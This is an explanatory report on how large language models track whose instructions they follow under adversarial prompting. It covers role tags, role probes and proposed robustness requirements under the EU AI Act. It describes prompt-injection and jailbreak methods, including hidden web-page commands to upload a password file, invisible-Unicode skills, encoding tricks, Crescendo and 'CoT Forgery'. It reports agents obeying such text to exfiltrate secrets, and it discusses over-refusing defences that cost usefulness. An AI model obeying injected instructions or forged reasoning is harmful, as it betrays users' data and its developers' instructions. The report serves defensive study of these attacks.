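# Stable interpretation in large language models under adversarial prompting

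## How a transformer reads a prompt and what an adversary can change in it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Companies use these models to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, programs that also let the model search the web, run commands, open files or send messages. The text that goes into the model is its prompt. In an agent, the prompt includes standing instructions from the application's developer, a request from the user, and web pages or documents from people neither of them knows. The agent is safe to use only if the model keeps following the right party's instructions, and interpreting them correctly, whatever the rest of the prompt looks like.

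A model has interpretive stability if its interpretation of who is instructing it, and to do what, does not change when its input changes in ways that carry no legitimate authority or relevant meaning. This report uses the term because the research literature has no settled name for the property. Adversarial steering is the deliberate use of input text to move a model away from the behaviour its authorised instructions call for.

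In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested an assistant that could run commands on its user's computer, where one file held passwords and access keys. The user asked for a summary of a web page containing a line, hidden from human visitors, that told the assistant to send that file to an outside server. An attack counted as successful if the assistant uploaded the file. With a plain hidden command and a single attempt, gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, sent the file in 26% of trials. The other models tested did so in at most 2%. These rates are low for a weak form of the attack, but they should be zero, because whoever wrote the web page has no authority to instruct the assistant.

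### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The two gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss) that represents the token in all later calculations.

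The embedding lookup depends only on the token. "Send" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger hid it in a page. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) base their analysis on the axiom that, after the lookup, no built-in label separates a trusted vector from an untrusted one.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 24 in gpt-oss-20b and 36 in the larger gpt-oss-120b. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation, and the layer changes that vector by adding the results of two operations to it. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, which is how a hidden line on a web page can affect what the assistant does.

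Attention is a weighted sum. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one attention unit (a "head") computes for the token at position *i*

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of the token at position *j*, *W* is a matrix of numbers fixed in training, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight that position *j* receives. The head works out these weights afresh for every prompt. It derives a "query" vector from position *i* and a "key" vector from each position *j*, scores how well they match, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that a token draws only on itself and on what came before it. Each gpt-oss layer runs 64 such heads side by side. In every other layer the heads look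 back over a window of only 128 tokens; in the rest they can reach the whole prompt, up to 131,072 tokens.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An agent acts by generating tokens in the same way. To upload a file, for example, it generates a command, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out.

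When the assistant has fetched the page and is about to produce its next token, the sum can therefore run over everything so far: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the page and the hidden line. Pant and colleagues split it accordingly, with *T* for the positions that hold trusted text and *U* for those that hold untrusted text:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}\, x_j W \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

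The same matrix *W* appears in both parts, and nothing in the architecture keeps the weights on the hidden line small. The assistant has to use the page to summarise it, so the weights on the page as a whole cannot be zero.

This doesn't prove that a transformer must obey the line. From the first layer onward, a token's activation depends on its surroundings, so the "send" in the page can end up with quite a different vector from a "send" in the user's request, and training can in principle teach a model to treat the two differently. But the model has to learn that separation, and what it learns may have gaps. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised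 queries, which guarantee that the database engine never executes the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee because, as he points out, they only ever predict the next token.

### One sequence, divided by role tags

Early language models simply continued the text they were given. Ye and colleagues note that such a model might have responded to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", as if it were the next item on a worksheet. Users worked around this by writing "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt, and developers later replaced these improvised labels with formal ones. A role is the labelled source of a stretch of text, and a role tag is the label.

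OpenAI's harmony format for the gpt-oss models is one example. Every message begins with a special token that marks its start. A short header then names the role, a second special token opens the content, and a third closes the message. The software joins all the messages in order into a single sequence. Harmony has five roles, listed here from the highest authority to the lowest.

| Role | What it carries | In the web-page example |
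|---|---|---|
| System | Settings such as the date, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools | The information that the model may browse |
| Developer | The application's instructions and any further tools | The assistant's job and the commands available to it |
| User | The user's input | The request for a summary |
| Assistant | The model's own output | Its reasoning about the request, the call that opens the page, the summary |
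| Tool | Whatever a tool returns | The page, hidden line included |

This order is the model's instruction hierarchy. When two messages conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher role. (OpenAI's "developer" message is what most other writers call the system prompt.) Models that reason before they answer write that reasoning into the same sequence. In Harmony, it goes under the assistant role in a separate "analysis" channel, which applications should not show to users. Other model families have equivalent roles but mark them with different special tokens, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, so a result found with one family's tags may not hold for another's.

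Ye and colleagues describe what the tags are supposed to convey. User text comes from outside, may be hostile, and needs a response. The model should trust its own reasoning and act on its conclusions. It should use tool output as information but never obey it. Under this scheme, the assistant should treat the line about the password file as another fact about the page, perhaps worth mentioning in the summary.

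Tags are a weak way to mark the source of a text. The label "tool" appears only once, in the message header, so a token deep inside a long page has no label of its own, and the model has to carry the information forward from the header through attention. The tags are also tokens, and their embeddings enter the same weighted sum as all the others. In a well-built system, the software inserts the tags and outsiders cannot, though Pant and colleagues classify such delimiters as forgeable. Even when the tags are genuine, experiments show that models often rely on how a text sounds.

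### What training adds

Tags affect a model's behavior only because of its training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, trillions of tokens for gpt-oss. This sets the weights, the billions of numbers in matrices such as *W*. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of good example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. When the reward comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this later stage, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse certain requests, resist jailbreaks and respect the instruction hierarchy.

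Retraining every weight takes a lot of computation. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, which has about 8.3 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter has 46,080 numbers to learn, roughly half of one per cent.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a token from a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation, such as whether the token is in a user message or a tool message. It measures the model without changing it. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

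### What the attacker controls, and wants

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by their capabilities. Two of these capabilities concern the prompt. Query access lets an attacker send messages to the model, and resource control lets them alter documents or pages that the model will later take in. Attackers also differ in what they know. Those with white-box access have the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a text will change the model's output, while those with black-box access see little more than the replies. NIST reports that some attack texts computed on open-weight models also work on closed ones, so attackers with only black-box access to a model can sometimes still use white-box methods against it.

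Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. In the direct form, the attacker is a user who writes messages to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to read a confidential system prompt or to make the application's tools do something the developer ruled out. For example, someone using the web-page assistant might try to persuade it to ignore a rule against opening certain folders.

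The hidden line in the page is the indirect form, in which the attacker controls only the page and never interacts with the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The user is often the victim. Attackers may want private data, as here, but NIST also lists falsified summaries, assistants disabled by pointless work, and emails that make an email assistant send copies of the same message to everyone in the address book. David C gives an example that doesn't involve an agent, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening model to approve it for interview.

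An attacker can easily hide text from people while leaving it readable to the model. A web page can contain the text in white letters on a white background, or in a comment that browsers don't display. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if the software passes the raw page to the model, the hidden text is included. An agent may read dozens of such outside texts in one task. Files that the user trusts can also contain hidden instructions. In one case in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the attacker took a legitimate security "skill", a file of instructions that extends an agent's abilities, from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible Unicode characters. The user had accepted the file as a trusted resource, and a person reading it would not have noticed the change.

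A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, who controls only their own messages and wants the forbidden output itself, such as instructions for making a drug. A jailbreak can work even when the model correctly identifies the request as the user's, so Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a more privileged role. The two attacks can also be combined, as when a hidden line in a web page contains a jailbreak.

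Multi-turn attacks exploit the way the prompt grows during a conversation. The attacker reads each reply and uses it to choose the next message. In an attack called Crescendo, which NIST describes, the attacker starts with harmless-looking questions and moves in small steps towards content that the model would have refused at the outset. Each answer is added to the prompt under the assistant role, and the model uses it in producing the next one. Crescendo's inventors first ran the attack by hand, then had another language model write the questions.

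Rewording and encoding change the form of a request but not its content. The attacker replaces words with synonyms, translates the request into a rarer language, swaps letters for lookalikes, or writes it in a code such as base64, which represents any data as a string of letters and digits. The attacker wants the model to comply with a request it refused in plain form, or to perform an upload in response to a hidden line that had no effect when written plainly. NIST attributes the success of such attacks to a mismatch in training. A capable model can decode base64 because its pre-training covered it, but its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary language. That safety training may not carry over to an encoded sentence, which shares few tokens with the original, so the model starts from different embeddings and has to recover the common meaning in its layers. Encoding can be combined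 with any of the other attacks, and it is the purest test of interpretive stability because it changes only the form of the request, which should not affect the model's decision.

All of these attacks work through text. Activation steering instead adds a chosen vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs, which pushes the output in a chosen direction, such as towards refusal, without changing the prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has, as does anyone who downloads open weights. People with that access can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, as OpenAI warned when it released gpt-oss. The author of the web page can do neither, and can only choose the words on the page, how they are written, and where they go.

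## What stable interpretation would require

A definition of interpretive stability has to draw on properties that researchers study under other names. One of these is invariance. The web-page assistant should make the same decision about the password file whether the hidden line is in English, in base64 or absent. But invariance alone is easy to achieve. An assistant that refuses every request never sends the file, but it never summarises a page either. An assistant that obeys every instruction it finds also treats all encodings alike. A stable model has to ignore changes that carry no authority or relevant meaning and still respond to changes that do.

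### Responding to legitimate changes

Researchers study the responsive half as steerability. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) defines this as a model's ability to adapt its outputs to the guidance, preferences, norms or constraints that users or developers provide. Steering is adversarial when the guidance comes from someone with no right to give it, or pushes the model to do something its authorised instructions forbid.

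Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure steerability as a distance. They had models rewrite texts and scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes each text a point in a four-dimensional space. If *z*\* is the point the user asked for and *ẑ* the point the model reached, the steering error is

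$$\lVert \hat{z} - z^{*} \rVert$$

This error has two parts. Miscalibration is the part along the direction of the request, where the model changed the text too much or too little. Side effects are changes the user didn't ask for, and they make up the part at right angles to the request. The median error for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random, and most of it came from side effects. When a user asked for a harder text and didn't mention formality, the model also made the text more formal. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects.

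The same split applies to decisions. Suppose the user tells the assistant to save its summaries in a notes folder from now on. The only control output that should change is whether the assistant writes to that folder. The assistant has responded too little if it doesn't save the summary there, and has produced a side effect if it also starts emailing the summary to colleagues.

Steerability research has mostly measured style. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) gave people a target headline and five attempts to make a model write it without using the headline's own words. It found steerability poor in all five models tested, all from 2024. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control weakens as the requested behaviour becomes more specific, but its benchmark leaves out tool use and multi-turn dialogue. Developers can't infer from either result how reliably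 an agent acts on a legitimate change to its instructions.

The two halves can also conflict, as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) found when they measured both in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* In one test, the model had to classify the sentiment of a text that ended by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the reply contained the word "murder", the model had answered the question when it should only have classified the text. The experimenters then moved the question into the instructions, where the model should answer it. Their utility score is the share of such questions that the model answers when they appear in the instructions. Their separation score is the share of those questions that it leaves unanswered when they appear in the data.

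If a test of stability doesn't measure usefulness, a model can score higher by doing less. When Zverev and colleagues trained seven small open-weight models to separate instructions from data, average separation rose from 37.5% to 95.5%, but utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama 2 7B fared worst, with separation rising from 44.3% to 93.3% while utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. These models are now old, and the trade-off isn't inevitable. With a better prompt, GPT-4 improved on both separation (to 95.3%) and utility (to 96.6%), although Zverev and colleagues caution that GPT-4 had also helped to write the test.

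### Semantic-Faithful Control

For the invariant half, Pant and colleagues offer a formal definition. A model satisfies Semantic-Faithful Control if, for every trusted text *s* and every pair of untrusted texts *u* and *u′*,

$$u \equiv_{\text{sem}} u' \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s \,\|\, u) = \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s \,\|\, u')$$

In the running example, *s* is the developer's instructions and *u* could be the web page. The double bar joins them into one sequence. *Y*(*s*‖*u*) gives the probability of every action the model might take in response to that sequence, including every piece of text it might write. The symbol Π<sub>ctrl</sub> keeps only the control outputs. Pant and colleagues count four kinds: refusing, authorising a tool call, choosing which policy applies, and authorising a write to memory. The relation ≡<sub>sem</sub> holds between two untrusted texts that have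 the same task-relevant meaning for the application. So if two versions of the page are equivalent in this sense, the assistant must be equally likely to send the file with either one.

This definition still allows the model's response to depend on the content of a request. The model may refuse a harmful request and accept a harmless one, but it cannot refuse a request in English and accept the same request in base64. Pant and colleagues cite an actual violation, a 2023 attack in which Zou and colleagues computed strings of meaningless tokens that turn refusals into compliance when an attacker adds them to a harmful request.

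Semantic-Faithful Control doesn't require the decision to be right. A model that sends the password file in 40% of trials, however the page is worded, satisfies the formula exactly. The formula also divides the prompt into only two parts, trusted and untrusted, and Pant and colleagues put the user's text in the untrusted part. But in an agent, the user has some authority, less than the developer's and more than a web page's. Interpretive stability therefore requires conditions about authority as well as this one about meaning.

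### Measuring how much an output changed

An informal proposal on an internet forum takes a different approach. It measures robustness as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a model's output distributions before and after a small change to the prompt. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

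It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when *Q* gives low probability to outcomes that *P* makes likely. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the assistant sends the file with probability 0.01 when it reads the original page and with probability 0.40 when it reads a reworded one. There are two outcomes, sending and not sending, so

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.40} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.60} \approx -0.04 + 0.50 = 0.46 \text{ nats}$$

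The formula isn't symmetric. Starting from the reworded page and comparing it with the original gives about 1.18 nats for the same pair of probabilities.

A harmless change, such as the user typing the request in a casual tone, might lower the probability that the model opens its reply with "Certainly" from 0.9 to 0.1. That first word alone contributes 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, nearly four times as much as the change in the decision about the file. Every later token adds its own expected divergence. If 300 tokens of summary add 0.05 nats each, the total grows by another 15 nats, even though the assistant's decisions may not have changed at all.

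Pant and colleagues gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a system prompt for a financial service with strict refusal rules, then added five kinds of injected text to an ordinary investment question. Both models refused the harmful part every time, but their replies changed in length, framing and cautionary wording. Pant and colleagues concede that these changes don't violate Semantic-Faithful Control on a strict reading, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

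A very small divergence over the full text would mean that any decision that can be read off the text has also barely changed, since the divergence over the decision is never larger. A large divergence could reflect a changed decision or just a different greeting. The divergence is also impractical to compute because there are far too many possible replies, so Zverev and colleagues look for a single telltale word. Their formal definition also allows KL divergence, but it compares replies to the same question placed among the instructions and among the data, and a large value is desirable in that case. Whether a divergence is good or bad therefore depends on whether the change to the input carried authority.

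Averaging over rewordings can also hide a successful attack. If one rewording in a thousand produces 0.46 nats and the others produce none, the average is 0.00046 nats, but an attacker will use the one that works. A more informative test compares only the control outputs and reports the probability of the forbidden one under the worst wording a tester can find.

### A working definition and its hard cases

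Put together, these pieces give a definition that a developer can apply. A model is interpretively stable in an application if its control outputs meet these conditions:

- Rewriting a text without changing its task-relevant meaning leaves them the same.
- Text from a source with no authority to instruct adds no tasks and grants no permissions.
- A legitimate instruction changes the control outputs it concerns, by the amount it asks for, and no others.

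Stable interpretation requires a decision about which texts mean the same, and Pant and colleagues leave that choice open. For their own argument, they use a narrow definition in which two texts are equivalent if they differ only in encoding, such as lookalike letters, base64 or an added string of empty tokens. Testers can generate such pairs with a program. Paraphrases and translations cover more of what attackers do, but people will disagree about whether some of them keep the same meaning. For example, "Clear out the old reports" could mean deleting them or moving them.

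This choice also determines whether Semantic-Faithful Control covers plain prompt injection. A page with the hidden line differs from the same page without it in more than encoding, so under the narrow relation the assistant may treat them differently. The two pages are equivalent only if a stranger's command counts as irrelevant to a person who wants a summary. That is a judgement about authority, which the working definition covers in a separate condition.

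Encoding can also be evidence of an attack. Legitimate web pages rarely contain base64 commands addressed to an assistant, so a developer may want the assistant to be more cautious with them. A strict requirement to treat a request the same way however it is encoded would rule out that caution. A practical test can instead count separately the cases where encoding turns a refusal into an upload, which are security failures, and those where it turns a proper answer into a refusal, which make the assistant less useful. The test needs both counts because a developer could otherwise pass it by making the assistant refuse all requests in less common languages.

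Stable interpretation is harder to define when a user adds honest new context. Suppose a user asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller, gets a cautious reply, and adds that she is a nurse on a hospital ward. Her job is relevant, so the model may answer in more detail. But a liar can type the same sentence, so no definition based on the text can separate the two cases. The developer has to decide how much an unverified claim may change what the model will answer, and a stable model applies that decision however the user phrases the claim. If the same sentence about the nurse appears in a web page, it should not change what the model will answer.

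*STEER-BENCH* counts role-playing as a form of steerability, so a stable model should be able to take on a character. If the user wants a summary in the voice of a pirate, nearly all the wording will change, but the control outputs should stay the same. If the pirate steals passwords in the story, his motives can't authorise the assistant to upload anything, because the upload would be real. Refusals take more judgement. A scene in which a chemist boasts about making a drug differs in content from a request for the recipe, unless the scene includes the recipe, so the tester has to compare what a reader could do with each output.

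A model with stable interpretation should still respond to good arguments and evidence. A user who points out an arithmetic mistake should get a corrected answer, and evidence on a web page should affect what the summary reports. Outside text can even legitimately affect a control output. If the user asks the assistant to book the cheapest flight on a page, the prices determine which flight it books. But the page can't give the assistant a new task, however persuasive its text is. Stable interpretation concerns whose instructions the model follows and what it takes them to mean, so a model can have it and still book the wrong flight because it believed a false price.

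Arguments spread over a conversation need an extra check. Suppose a user persuades a model to drop a refusal over ten turns. The tester can put every relevant fact from those turns into one message and send it to the same model in a new conversation. If the model still refuses, the gradual build-up rather than the facts probably changed the earlier decision.

### From a property to a requirement

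Nobody can verify by testing that a property holds "for every pair of texts", and Pant and colleagues argue that models with shared embeddings cannot guarantee it. A developer or a customer can still set a testable requirement if they state who attacks, how often, how many failures are acceptable and with what confidence, how much usefulness may be lost to the defence, and when the result expires. An example for the web-page assistant follows, with illustrative numbers.

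1. Threat model: The attacker controls everything on the pages that the assistant opens, including text that people can't see, and knows how the defences work. The attacker cannot change the developer's instructions, the user's messages or the role tags. An attack succeeds if the assistant sends any part of a protected file to an address that the user has not approved.
2. Attempts: For each task, the attacker may try 100 versions of the page and may revise each one after seeing the last result. A single success means that the assistant has failed the task.
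3. Failure rate: The assistant fails fewer than 1% of tasks, with 95% confidence. The tester draws the tasks at random from a pool that the developer has not used for training.
4. Usefulness: On harmless tasks, the defences lower the completion rate by no more than two percentage points. These tasks include translated and encoded pages, and pages with instructions meant for human readers. When the user legitimately changes an instruction, the assistant carries out the change in at least 95% of cases and changes no other control output.
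5. Retesting: The developer repeats the test before releasing a change to the model, its instructions, its tools, its defences or the software that assembles the prompt. The developer also repeats it after any successful attack in use, and at least every six months.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed on about 63% of tasks. To keep failures below 1% of tasks over the same 100 attempts, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

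The confidence level determines the size of the test. If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of *n* tasks without a failure would have probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 tasks without a failure support the claim, at up to 29,900 attempts. If the assistant fails once, the tester needs 473 tasks in total. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 tasks without a failure. The confidence level accounts only for random variation in which tasks are chosen. A larger sample doesn't correct for the possibility that a more skilled attacker would succeed more often than the tester on the same tasks.

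Without the 95% requirement in the usefulness clause, the silent assistant from the start of this section would pass with a perfect security score.

### What European rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The text quoted here, from the European Commission's *Article 15*, predates this summer's amendments to the Act. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and inconsistencies, and resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. This language fits a web page carrying injected instructions well, but a paying user who jailbreaks the model is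 less obviously an "unauthorised third party".

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, though the European Commission is reviewing that threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. One leaked password file would hardly count as a systemic risk, so a provider could meet this duty without testing for the web-page assistant's weakness.

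| Part of the requirement | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, with several attack types named | Systemic risks, with no attacker specified |
| Attempts allowed | No number | No number |
| Tolerated failure rate | "Appropriate"; "as resilient as possible" | No number |
| Limit on lost usefulness | Providers declare accuracy levels, with no set minimum | No limit |
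| Retest conditions | Consistent performance over the lifecycle, with no test interval | Protocols must reflect the state of the art, with no test interval |

As of October 2026, only Article 55 applies. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The high-risk rules, including Article 15, were due to apply to most systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. Article 15 would therefore cover the job applicant's hidden instruction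 to a CV-screening model from December 2027.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The law firm Cooley reports that key technical standards for assessing compliance were not yet available, so companies were unsure how to show that they complied. The Act relies on such standards for detail that its articles omit. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a provider is presumed to comply if it follows a European harmonised standard covering its duties. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in both articles and try to connect their legal terms to what machine-learning researchers can measure. For now, Fraunhofer FOKUS's guide *Article 15* lists the thoroughness of robustness testing among the points that need a contextual assessment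 rather than a yes-or-no answer.

In December 2025 the standards body ETSI released a more specific European document, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles that run from design to end of life, and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks they address. The article mentions no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of attempts. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI was still developing the conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the standard.

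## How models judge whose words they are reading

A stable model gives no authority to text from a source that has none, so it has to track where each part of its prompt came from. Role tags are supposed to supply that information, but Ye and colleagues argue that models rely far more on how a text sounds. They call the resulting error role confusion, in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. On this account, the web-page assistant sends the password file because the hidden line sounds like a request from its user, even though the line is inside a message tagged as tool output.

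The assistant's behaviour alone can't confirm this. An assistant that obeys the line may have mistaken it for the user's request, or may have correctly identified it as part of the page and obeyed it anyway. Telling these apart requires examining the activations.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are linear probes that estimate what role a model assigns to each token. A probe trained on tagged conversations could score well just by detecting style, such as whether the text is a question, because text in user tags is mostly questions and requests and text in reasoning tags is mostly analysis.

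To remove that clue, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the assistant's answer and tool output. The words were identical under all five roles, so the probe couldn't use them to tell the roles apart. They also added random filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role, and left the tag tokens out of the training data. The probe could therefore learn only how a tag changes the activations of the text inside it.

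They trained a separate classifier at each layer. For a token with activation *h*, the estimated probability of role *r* is

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

where the classifier learns a vector *w<sub>r</sub>* and a number *b<sub>r</sub>* for each role. The scores take their names from the roles. A token's Userness is its probability of being user text, and its CoTness (from "chain of thought") is its probability of being the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, a kind of text it had never met in training.

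### When style and tags disagree

The main demonstration uses a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, including the model's reasoning. It runs the same words through the model under three tagging conditions and averages CoTness over the tokens that were originally reasoning.

With the correct tags, the reasoning scored 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's answers 5%. With all the tags removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, as if a user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its Userness was only 2%.

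The probe was not trained to recognize reasoning style, so its high scores on untagged reasoning-style text in the middle condition are surprising. They occur because text in this style changes the activations along the same direction as a reasoning tag does. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags both affect one internal feature, roughly "this is my reasoning". In the last condition, where the two conflict, style has the larger effect on that feature.

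They repeated the test on four open-weight models with user messages from 200 real conversations, but put the messages in tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. If the models judged whose words they were reading by the tags, Userness would fall to around zero.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
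| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags do have some effect, but a small one, and it does not grow in the later layers.

For system prompts, the misleading cue is position. Ye and colleagues placed a correctly tagged system prompt about 100 tokens into a scrambled, untagged conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The prompt's Systemness was about 5%, while that of untagged text at the very start was close to 100%. This may help explain why swapping text between system and user messages often doesn't change what a model does.

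The phrase "one internal feature" is slightly stronger than the probe can support. The scores depend only on how far an activation points along the vectors *w*, and Ye and colleagues note in a footnote that the two signals are the same only up to overlapping projections. A model could store the tag separately in another direction, which a probe trained on neutral web text would be unlikely to isolate. The experiment shows that style can overwhelm the signal that tags normally produce, but not that the information about the true source is gone.

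### From confusion to obedience

To test whether the misreading affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues devised CoT Forgery, an attack that adds text imitating the model's own reasoning and concluding that the request is allowed. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests, making one attempt per request. The models had complied with at most 4% of such requests in plain form or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%. In the web-page test, forged reasoning raised the rate at which assistants tried to send the password file to between 56% and 70%.

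If a model recognised the forged permission as someone else's argument, it should have judged the argument on its merits. Ye and colleagues tested this by basing the permission on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument made almost no difference.

The style of the forged reasoning had a large effect on whether the attack succeeded. In the style ablation, a second language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, with instructions to keep the content and drop the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. Probe scores fell too. On gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness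 before the rewrite and 29% after, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

For ordinary prompt injection they needed a different way to vary the perceived role, because user messages have no uniform style. They wrote one fixed command to upload a secrets file and 212 templates to put around it. Some templates labeled the text in plain words as coming from the user or from a tool, some used the chat formatting of other models, and some were meaningless filler. They then hid the wrapped commands in Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, measuring the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that labeled the command as user text were only 24% of the total but made up the entire top 5% by Userness. A plain-text label for the speaker can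 therefore shift the same signal as a real tag.

Differences in framing were associated with a 35-fold difference in how often the agent obeyed, even though the command, its true source and the authority behind it stayed the same. This result bears directly on interpretive stability because the framing should not have affected whether the agent obeyed.

### Perceiving a role and recognising an attack

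Many models resist ordinary injections well, and they could be doing so in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorisation. With role perception, the assistant recognises the hidden line as part of a web page and so does not treat it as an instruction. With attack memorisation, it has learned in training that requests to upload password files are usually attacks, and it refuses this request because it resembles those attacks.

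Only role perception should carry over to new attacks, because it doesn't depend on the command's content or phrasing. A hidden instruction to move a meeting or recommend a certain hotel resembles no famous attack, but it has no more authority than the line about the password file. An assistant that relies on memorisation must have learned each such pattern separately. It may also refuse when the user wants to back up the password file, which would fail the third condition of the working definition.

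Memorisation causes a further problem for a model's own reasoning. If a model can't tell its real reasoning from a forgery, it can defend itself only by distrusting everything that sounds like reasoning, including its own. Its written reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do. The paper's first author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, suspects that heavy adversarial training already has this effect. He has only anecdotal evidence that models that are good at noticing tampering with their own replies also seem to resist injections better. Forged reasoning has since succeeded less often on newer models, but that alone can't show which of the two mechanisms improved.

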